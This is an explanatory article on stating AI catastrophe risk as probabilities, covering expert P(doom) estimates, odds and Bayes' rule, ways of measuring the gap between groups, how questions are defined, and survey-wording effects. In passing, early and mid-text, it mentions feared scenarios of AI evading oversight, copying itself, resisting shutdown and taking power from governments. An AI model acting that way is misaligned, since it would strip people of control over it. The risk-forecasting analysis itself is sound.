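# Stating and narrowing expert disagreement about catastrophic AI risk with probabilities

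## What the experts disagree about, and what a yes-or-no answer hides

Experts disagree about how likely artificial intelligence is to kill a large part of humanity or permanently end human control over the future. Their estimates run from practically zero to near certainty, and many of them helped build the technology. The worst outcome they consider is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Some surveys also count a permanent loss of human control. A person's estimate of the probability of such an outcome is informally called P(doom), and people often give one without saying what counts as doom or by when. Researchers who study the dispute call people with high estimates "concerned" and people with low estimates "skeptical".

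Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), divided the feared routes to catastrophe into two groups. People might use very capable AI systems to make biological or chemical weapons or attack infrastructure, or they might lose control of systems that could then evade oversight, copy themselves and resist shutdown. Many who worry about these risks also fear a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster than its makers can follow, leaving little time to notice and correct a fault. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), reported optimists' replies that societies have usually adapted to new dangers and that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and run things in the physical world. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, made the narrower point to Scripps News, for *How AI could trigger the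 apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that assembling a pathogen depends on sequence, temperature and order, and that one misplaced piece ruins it.

### Who stands where

The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, then told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate. In the same interview, he called it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1% and added that nobody knows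 how to make a sensible estimate (NDTV, *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*).

Hinton usually gives a range of 10–20%, which makes allowance for colleagues who worry less. In 2024 he put his personal estimate above 50%. That higher figure appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations published by If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The collection lists worried experts, so it doesn't show how common their worry is. It includes Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and gave around 20% in 2023, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who gave more than 80% the same year, up from about 20% two years earlier. Also in 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that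 humanity irreversibly spoils its future in that period at 46%. One person's estimate can therefore more than double depending on which event it covers. The highest of these estimates, 99.99%, is from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

The skeptical side offers fewer numbers. Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, put the risk below 0.01% in 2024. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 1 October 2026) reported that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, put the chance that AI destroys the world by 2030 at 0%, according to NDTV Profit in *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also dismissed extinction by 2030 in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), but wrote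 that AI already does harm and carries many real risks. Some skeptics avoid numbers because they think none has a scientific basis. Hinton partly agrees, and calls his own range a gut feeling.

### Credence, odds and Bayes' rule

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability from 0 to 1. It depends on what the person knows and how they weigh it, so two people can hold different credences about the same event without either making an arithmetic mistake. Each person's own credences must still be consistent, so someone who gives 20% to a catastrophe by 2100 must give 80% to there being none.

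Odds are another way to state the same belief. If p is the probability of an event, the odds are p / (1 − p). A 20% probability of catastrophe gives odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, or 1 to 4, meaning that catastrophe is a quarter as likely as no catastrophe. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 10, each tenfold change in the odds changes the log-odds by 1.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) |
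|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 to 1 | +1.28 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −0.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −0.95 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −2.00 |
| 0.12% | 1 to 832 | −2.92 |
| 0.001% | 1 to 99,999 | −5.00 |

The logarithm matters most for probabilities near zero. A chart with an ordinary percentage scale would hardly separate 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. On the log-odds scale they are about one step apart, which is appropriate because each is ten times less probable than the one before.

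A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. The probability of A given B equals the probability of both divided by the probability of B. Christiano's 20% is conditional because it assumes that someone builds powerful AI. A person who doubts that anyone will build it could accept his figure and still have a low overall estimate.

Conditional probabilities can also reveal disagreement between people who give the same overall estimate. Suppose two researchers both put the risk at 40%, and both think an international treaty on AI has a 50% chance of happening. One believes the treaty would make no difference, so her estimate is 40% with or without it. Her colleague's estimate is 5% with a treaty and 75% without, which gives an overall risk of (0.5 × 5%) + (0.5 × 75%) = 40%. He therefore has much more reason than she does to work for the treaty. *If Anyone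 Builds It* objects to single P(doom) figures because a high number may come from someone who thinks disaster is unavoidable or from someone who thinks people could prevent it but will not.

Bayes' rule describes how a credence should change when evidence arrives. Someone who gives catastrophe a 20% probability can picture 1,000 equally probable futures, of which 200 contain a catastrophe and 800 do not. If a warning sign would appear in 80% of the catastrophic futures but only 20% of the others, it would appear in 160 of the 200 and 160 of the 800. Once the sign has appeared, only those 320 futures remain possible, and half of them end in catastrophe, so the credence should rise from 20% to 50%.

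In odds the calculation takes one line:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 80% / 20% = 4. Multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by 4 gives odds of 1 to 1. On the log-odds scale this multiplication becomes addition, so a given piece of evidence shifts every reader's estimate by the same amount in the same direction, wherever they started.

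Under this rule, no evidence could ever change the mind of someone who gives exactly 0%, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by. Huang presumably means that the chance by 2030 is too small to bother with, but that could be one in a thousand or one in a billion. The same evidence might make a one-in-a-thousand chance alarming and leave a one-in-a-billion chance negligible.

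### What the labels lose

*The Conversation* asked five specialists a yes-or-no question in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, and three said no. An expert who put the probability at 2% could honestly have given either answer, depending on whether they took "pose a risk" to mean that catastrophe was possible or that it was likely. In a 2022 survey of 738 attendees of two academic AI conferences, which *If Anyone Builds It* cites, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. If "yes" meant a chance of at least 10%, those respondents would split almost evenly between yes and no, though many of them may have given estimates close to 10%.

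The public debate would call two people deniers if one put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 0.001%. If the catastrophe is the death of all of the about 8.3 billion people alive, a 1% chance amounts to 83 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability), and a 0.001% chance to 83,000. The person who says 1% may well want strong precautions and resent being grouped with people who see nothing to guard against.

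The label "believer" covers an equally wide range of views, from someone at 95%, who expects the catastrophe, to someone at 10%, who expects to avoid it. Hinton told the *Guardian* that he does not regard himself as a doomer, 444 reported in *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas* (2026). That is consistent with his estimate of 10–20%, since he can think extinction worth warning about without thinking it likely. Asked what his numbers were for, he said that nobody boards a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, according to Infobae in *El 'padrino de la IA' advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026).

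The labels "denier" and "believer" can separate people whose estimates are much closer to each other than to others in their own camps. Measured in odds, a denier at 1% and a believer at 10% differ by a factor of 11. The same denier differs from one at 0.001% by a factor of about 1,000, and the same believer differs from one at 95% by a factor of 171.

### Measuring the gap

At the end of a debate project in 2023, concerned participants gave a median estimate of 20% for the probability of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and skeptical participants gave 0.12%. The difference is 19.9 percentage points. The ratio of the probabilities (0.20 / 0.0012) is about 167, and the ratio of the odds (0.25 / 0.0012014) is about 208.

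Percentage points suit questions about stakes because expected losses rise in proportion to probability. With 8.3 billion lives at risk, a 20% probability means about 1.7 billion expected deaths, and 0.12% means about 10 million. But percentage points barely reflect even large proportional changes in small probabilities. If the skeptics cut their estimate tenfold, from 0.12% to 0.012%, the gap would widen by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

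The ratio of probabilities is useful for comparing how much people should value reducing the risk. Other things equal, the person at 20% should value removing the whole risk 167 times as much as the person at 0.12% does. The ratio's weakness is that it depends on which outcome one describes. The same two people give 80% and 99.88% to the absence of catastrophe, and those numbers differ by a factor of only 1.25.

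The ratio of odds doesn't have this weakness, because swapping the event for its absence only inverts the ratio, from 208 to 1 to 1 to 208. It is the natural measure for questions about evidence. To move a skeptic from 0.12% to 20%, the evidence would need a combined likelihood ratio of 208. Four independent warning signs with a likelihood ratio of 4 each would be slightly more than enough (4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256). The ratio of odds also separates estimates near certainty that look close on the other measures. Estimates of 95% and 99.99% are only five points apart, but their odds differ by a factor of more than 500.

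Since the measures respond to different things, a gap can shrink on one while it grows on another.

| Change | Concerned | Skeptical | Gap in points | Ratio of probabilities | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 | 208 |
| Both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 | 50% | 0.48% | 49.5 | 105 | 208 |
| Both become less worried | 10% | 0.03% | 10.0 | 333 | 370 |
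| Only the skeptics move | 20% | 1% | 19.0 | 20 | 25 |

In the second row, both sides interpret the same evidence in the same way and apply Bayes' rule correctly, yet the gap between them in percentage points more than doubles. In the last row, the skeptics' estimate rises more than eightfold, which would look like almost no change in a headline that gave only percentage points. A report that two groups have converged or diverged should therefore give all four numbers, the estimates before and after for each side.

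### What narrowing can mean

The most obvious way to narrow a disagreement, and the easiest to measure, is to bring the two sides' estimates closer together. But closer estimates aren't necessarily more accurate, because people can converge out of tiredness or politeness as well as because they have learned something. Suppose the available evidence best supports an estimate of 15%, and a long, friendly discussion moves the concerned side from 20% to 2% and the skeptics from 0.12% to 1%. The gap has almost closed, but the average of the two estimates has fallen from about 10% to 1.5%, which is much further from 15%.

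A disagreement can also narrow when both sides learn what it is about, even if neither changes its probability. LeCun's disagreement with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, starts before any question of danger. LeCun holds that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, Alliancy reported in *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026). Xing's doubt is about a later step, the physical work of making a pathogen. Skeptics with these different reasons might give the same probability but need different evidence to change it, and comparing their probabilities would not reveal that difference.

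People who disagree about the probability may also agree on what to do. A person at 1% and a person at 20% could support the same safety tests for the same systems, even if each finds the other's reasons exaggerated or too mild. People who are both alarmed can also act differently. In the week that Coxon left Anthropic in protest, Christiano warned that "most people could die" if humanity permanently lost control of superintelligence. That same week, Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he joined the board of OpenAI, one of the two companies that Coxon had accused.

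## Defining the event, the date and the conditions

A probability of catastrophe means little unless the question specifies which event counts, by when, what makes AI its cause, and what the forecaster should assume about AI progress and society's response. These choices can change an estimate more than weeks of debate. In the 2023 debate project, the skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over eight weeks. Their median was 1% when the organisers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years.

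### Which event

Extinction is the narrowest choice of event. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast and debated global risks, defined it as a human population below 5,000. It also covered catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity (about 830 million people today) within five years. Because of the five-year window, a famine that killed 12% of humanity evenly over ten years would not count.

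The participants included experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. The median AI expert put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3% and of an AI-caused catastrophe at 12%. The median superforecaster put them at 0.38% and 2.13%. Both groups thought catastrophe was about four to six times as likely as extinction.

Defining existential catastrophe requires defining "unrecoverable". *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues on the 2023 project, counts extinction, as well as any collapse in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million for at least a million years. Forecasters can reason about these thresholds, though nobody could check whether a collapse lasted that long.

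The definition leaves out many ways of losing control. Suppose AI systems take power from every government, the economy booms, and a few million people live on with no say in anything. Neither kind of collapse has happened. Someone who thinks an AI takeover has a 20% chance of happening, and that three in four takeovers would leave a world like this, should report only a 5% chance of existential catastrophe through takeover. The project's designers considered including permanent dystopia but could not find workable criteria for it. Control is a matter of degree, and a government that always follows an AI adviser's recommendations may or may not have lost it. One possible test is whether the AI systems could easily kill everyone if they chose to.

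The project's median estimates show how much the choice of event affects the gap between the two sides.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptical | Concerned ÷ skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |
| Existential catastrophe (final estimate) | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
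| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Human misuse of AI causes a large fall in well-being | 2% | 4% | 0.5 |

The skeptics are more worried than the other side about the last outcome. When the outcome changes from existential catastrophe to the death of 60% of humanity, the ratio between the two sides' probabilities falls from 167 to 32, but the gap grows from about 20 to 31 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that skeptics find mass death more plausible than existential catastrophe partly because people in remote places are hard to kill and societies might respond in time.

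### Accidents and the expert panel

Estimates are much higher for large accidents. The best recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since 2025. The institute also organised the XPT and the debate project. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. It also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute weights to represent the US population. Panelists give forecasts and written reasons, mostly on questions whose answers can be checked later.

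According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The ninth survey, Wave 9, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that, before the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median estimates of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Assuming such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave it a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. For experts, that implies roughly a 16% chance by 2031 (62% × 25%). Experts most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed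 by military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower.

A software failure could meet this definition by costing $100 billion without killing anyone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave the same sum, or a million deaths, as an example of a catastrophic outcome, and its expert panel put the probability for 18 of 24 AI risks above 10% by 2030. LEAP's experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, but they were estimating the chance that 10% of humanity would die. Comparing the two figures would suggest a thirtyfold disagreement, although the two groups answered different questions.

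### By what date

The table gives median estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, defined as 10% of humanity dying within five years. The AI models' figures are the median forecasts of four leading models, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
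| LEAP experts, no scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| XPT experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The institute's summary of Wave 9 gives only experts' medians for this question, so the superforecasters' figures here are from the XPT. Those figures are for the same threshold, but they are four years older and aren't conditional on any particular speed of AI progress. The XPT and LEAP used different panels, so the fall in experts' estimates for 2100, from 12% to 5%, doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

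People can check a forecast with a near deadline while it still matters, but a near deadline can exclude most of the risk. More than half of the LEAP experts' 5% probability falls between 2050 and 2100. A question that runs to 2100 covers those later decades, but Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions with horizons of two years or less.

The deadline also changes the apparent size of the disagreement. In the XPT, the experts' estimate was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but less than 6 times as high for 2100. Yet the gap grew from 0.34 to nearly 10 percentage points.

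### A thousand years

In one survey during the 2023 project, Rosenberg and colleagues broadened the outcomes and extended the time horizon. The outcomes were extinction caused by AI or its misuse, a halving of the population, and a fall in people's average rating of their lives to below 4 out of 10. Participants estimated, for each period, the chance that at least one of these would happen.

| Period | Concerned | Skeptical |
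|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The researchers emphasised the risk over a thousand years, found by subtracting the last row from 100%. The concerned side put it at 40% and the skeptics at 30%.

Two changes produced this result. Broadening the outcomes while keeping the 2100 deadline cut the ratio of the two sides' odds from 208 to 6.5, but widened the gap between their probabilities from 19.9 to 27.4 percentage points. Extending the deadline then cut the ratio to 1.6 and the gap to 10 points.

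The exact closeness of the totals deserves little weight. The median skeptic gave a 70% chance of avoiding all these outcomes, which implies a 30% chance that one occurs. But the skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to 39.6%, because the median in each row can come from a different person. That sum almost matches the concerned group's sum of 39%, yet the skeptics' 70% was higher than the estimates of at least three quarters of the concerned group.

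The survey shows some agreement. Most skeptics did not claim that AI is incapable of doing enormous harm, and several described their estimates as worryingly high. But the total combines very different fears, so someone who expects extinction in the 2040s can give the same number as someone who expects miserable lives under misused AI in the 2600s.

The two sides also gave very different dates for when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 skeptics answering "never". Some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad. Skeptics argued that many important tasks would still need people, that AI's physical abilities would lag behind its mental ones, and that societies might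 choose not to deploy powerful systems.

The new question was therefore about a different issue, but it helped show that the sides disagree less about whether AI could ever do great harm than about when and in what form. A skeptic who expects four centuries of warning can accept a 30% long-run risk and still see little urgency. The 1,000-year result does not narrow the original disagreement about extinction or collapse by 2100.

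### What counts as caused by AI

Suppose a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a virus that kills a billion people. One forecaster might blame the AI because the terrorist could not have done it alone, while another might blame the terrorist. In Wave 9, the LEAP experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe "directly caused by AI", while the AI models estimated the probability of one in which AI was the "proximate cause". Both phrases leave some such cases unclear, and the difference in wording may explain part of the gap between the models' 6% by 2050 and the experts' 2%. The models' individual estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

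A looser rule counts any catastrophe that would not have happened without AI. This includes the terrorist's virus, but it will cover more catastrophes as AI spreads through armies, laboratories and power grids. The Forecasting Research Institute met this problem when it compared AI catastrophes with catastrophes from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 10% for AI and 15% for all causes. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. Experts who gave AI a larger share argued that it was becoming part of nearly every path to catastrophe, while those who gave it a smaller share treated the other dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

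One solution is to ask about each route separately, as the 2023 survey did with misuse, intentional killing by AI and unintentional killing by AI. Another is to also ask about deaths from any cause, so that experts can estimate the total risk without having to attribute the deaths to a particular cause. In Wave 9, the median expert put that total risk at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

### What the forecast assumes

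For many Wave 9 questions, panelists made forecasts conditional on a particular speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's estimate of the probability of catastrophe was about 12 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2030, and 5 times as high for 2050 and 2100. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel reasoned that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

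Experts' forecasts of other harms also rose with the speed of progress. Their median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. They expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two until 2040 when no scenario was assumed. With rapid progress, they gave a roughly 25% chance that the number would reach four or more, and a 5% chance of five or more.

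Such conditions can show where people disagree. Suppose AI progress by 2030 will be either slow or rapid. Ana and Ben accept the LEAP experts' medians for 2100, but Ana thinks rapid progress is much more likely than Ben does. Carla and Dev agree on the chance of rapid progress but disagree about how dangerous it would be.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk if slow | Total risk |
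|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 10% | 2% | 8.4% |
| Ben | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2.8% |
| Carla | 50% | 14.8% | 2% | 8.4% |
| Dev | 50% | 3.6% | 2% | 2.8% |

Ana's total is (0.8 × 10%) + (0.2 × 2%) = 8.4%, and Ben's is (0.1 × 10%) + (0.9 × 2%) = 2.8%. Their totals differ by a factor of three even though they agree on how dangerous a given kind of AI would be. Once they see how fast AI has progressed by 2030, they will both estimate 10% or both estimate 2%. Carla and Dev report the same two totals, but rapid progress would double the gap between their estimates, from 5.6 to 11.2 percentage points. Ana and Ben should therefore discuss how fast AI will improve, while Carla and Dev should discuss how dangerous it would be.

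Ana and Ben's kind of disagreement can explain only a limited gap between totals. A total is an average of the conditional estimates, so theirs must lie between 2% and 10% and can differ by a factor of five at most. The totals of the concerned and skeptical groups of 2023 differed by a factor of 167. Yet the groups gave similar probabilities that AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with medians of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the skeptics. Most of their disagreement must therefore have been about what would happen after that.

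A survey should ask directly for the probability of each scenario. In LEAP's first waves, panelists predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers objected. An expected share differs from a probability because a person can be certain that 23% of a panel will choose a scenario, just as they can be certain that a candidate will win 23% of the vote.

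Conditional forecasts also don't show what would happen if someone intervened. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw: people ask what will happen if a party wins an election when they want to know what its victory would cause. A world with rapid AI progress may also have fiercer competition between countries or weaker regulation. The experts' 10% and 2% therefore don't imply that slowing AI down would reduce the risk by eight percentage points.

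A forecast also needs to state what it assumes about society's response. Some Wave 9 panelists expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules before AI could kill 10% of humanity. Someone who puts the risk at 30% without new rules and 4% with them, and who thinks the rules are 90% likely, has an overall estimate of 6.6%. That person could honestly warn of a 30% risk if no rules are adopted while forecasting a 6.6% risk overall.

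The median expert and the median superforecaster in Wave 9 both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as a restriction on initial public release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

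### A checklist

A well-posed question allows a stranger to decide after the deadline whether the event happened. Its author should be able to confirm that:

- the event has a threshold, such as a number of deaths, and a period in which the world must reach it;
- forecasters can answer separately for deaths and money if either would count;
- the deadline is a calendar date;
- the rule for causation covers misuse, accidents and wars in which AI plays a part;
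- any scenarios cover every possibility without overlapping;
- forecasters know whether to predict society's response or assume a particular one;
- someone has the job of deciding borderline cases.

For the last point, Rosenberg and colleagues specified that powerful AI would count as having arrived when more than 60% of a panel of economists agreed that it had. Another of the project's questions depended on what counted as an AI system showing certain dangerous sub-goals. One participant called his forecast on it "essentially meaningless" because the outcome depended entirely on who would judge.

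Other faults show up in the answers:

| Sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| People give the same number for 2050 and 2100, or for extinction and 10% of humanity dead | They are expressing general worry and ignoring the details |
| Someone gives extinction by 2100 a higher probability than the death of 10% of humanity by then | They have misread one of the definitions |
| The total risk lies outside the range of the conditional risks | The scenarios leave something out, or the forecaster has made an error |
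| Written reasons describe a takeover when the question is about deaths | The question leaves out the event that the forecaster fears |
| Two people give the same number but disagree about whether an imagined case would count | They are forecasting different events |

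## Asking for the number

Two people who read the same definition of catastrophe and hold much the same view of it can still give very different probabilities, because the answer also depends on how the question is worded and who is asked. The most extreme known example comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT.

### Percentages and odds

The organisers asked 912 college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The graduates answered in percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians.

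The organisers surveyed the same pool again with a different form. It listed ten events with known probabilities, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for AI-caused extinction.

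The second AI estimate is 600,000 times smaller than the first. In expected deaths, that is the difference between 166 million and about 277.

One explanation is that the percentage format inflated the first answers. People mostly see percentages in settings such as elections, where they range from about 5% to 95%, so 1% can feel like the bottom of the scale. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes a general tendency to overestimate the probability of rare events and avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. Someone whose considered view would be 0.1% could also answer many percentage points too high, but at most 0.1 points too low.

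A journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she was an optimist and then offered about 15%, according to Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

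The rival explanation is that the examples lowered the second answers. A list that includes lightning deaths and future presidents suggests that very small numbers are expected. In follow-up work, the institute removed the lowest examples, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thought they might be badly calibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk was very low. If they meant only that, 2% and 1 in 30 million are both ways of saying "very unlikely" with whatever small number was available on the form, and neither is a credence in any useful sense.

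The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects. A better test would randomly assign people to one of four forms, asking for either percentages or odds, with or without the same examples. Readers proposed similar tests in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

In September 2024, Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters, and no such test appears to have been published since. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in those groups because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still matter. Such an effect would matter to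 anyone who uses the estimates to decide how much to spend on prevention, but it matters less for the size of the disagreement if the format affects both sides equally. If percentages had inflated everyone's estimate tenfold, correcting for this would lower the concerned group's 20% to 2% and the skeptics' 0.12% to 0.012%. The gap would shrink from 19.9 percentage points to 2, but the concerned group's estimate would still be 167 times the skeptics'.

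Researchers can test which format works better by asking about small risks whose frequency is known. Karger tried this on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is one anecdote, and extinction, unlike stings, has no record to check estimates against, but it shows that examples don't always lower people's estimates. At the time of the interview, a larger experiment led by Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Its early results suggested that some ways of asking about small probabilities produce more accurate answers than others.

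### What AI researchers said in 2023

AI researchers' answers change with the wording too, though by much less. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The survey was the third in a series, after those of 2016 and 2022.

Almost everyone answered a general question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task. Each person then saw one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", a broader event than extinction alone.

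| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcomes, assuming such AI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

A journalist could truthfully report any number in the last two columns as the researchers' estimate.

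The median in the last row is twice the median in the second row, but the probability should be no higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end in extinction or disempowerment. Different people answered the two questions, but the difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 survey showed the same pattern. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine, and people then judge it more likely.

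The general question produced the lowest mean, although respondents had to assume that the powerful AI exists. They also had to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have reminded them how many other things could happen.

Forecasts of when AI will arrive moved even more. Half the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of happening, and the others gave the chance that it would happen by a given year. The even-odds date for AI that beats humans at every task was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. When the question was about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the combined even-odds date moved from 2047 to 2116. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have changed their view of the whole.

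*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compared the same two formats with 1,147 members of the public. Their answers were more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate, when the question fixed the probability and asked for the quantity.

Grace and colleagues acknowledged that such effects count against the accuracy of their results, and cited the XPT's experiment as an extreme case. They doubted that examples of small risks would lower their respondents' estimates as drastically, because researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. But those researchers could have thought more about the subject because they were already worried about it.

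### Why the median is 5% and the mean is 16%

The second row of the table gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the same 1,321 answers. Ten invented answers show how this can happen:

0%, 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 35%, 80%

The middle two answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 160, so the mean is 16%. The two most worried people account for 115 of those 160 points. If the person who answered 80% had answered 20%, the mean would be 10% and the median would still be 5%.

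The median describes a typical respondent, and the mean is the probability a reader should adopt if they trust every respondent equally. Neither shows how much the respondents disagree. In the real survey, the middle half of the answers to this question spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of the researchers gave 19% or more. A headline saying that AI researchers put the risk at 5% wrongly suggests that they agreed.

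The public's answers to surveys are lopsided in the same way. Rethink Priorities (2024) reported that Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

### Who answers

That 15% is more than seven times the 2% that the XPT's college graduates gave when answering in percentages. The two surveys differed in both samples and questions, so we can't attribute the gap to either alone. Even the share of people who think of AI as a threat depends on how they are asked. When the polling company YouGov let Americans pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, about 17% chose AI or robots. Rethink Priorities noted that when the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to name three causes unprompted, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI.

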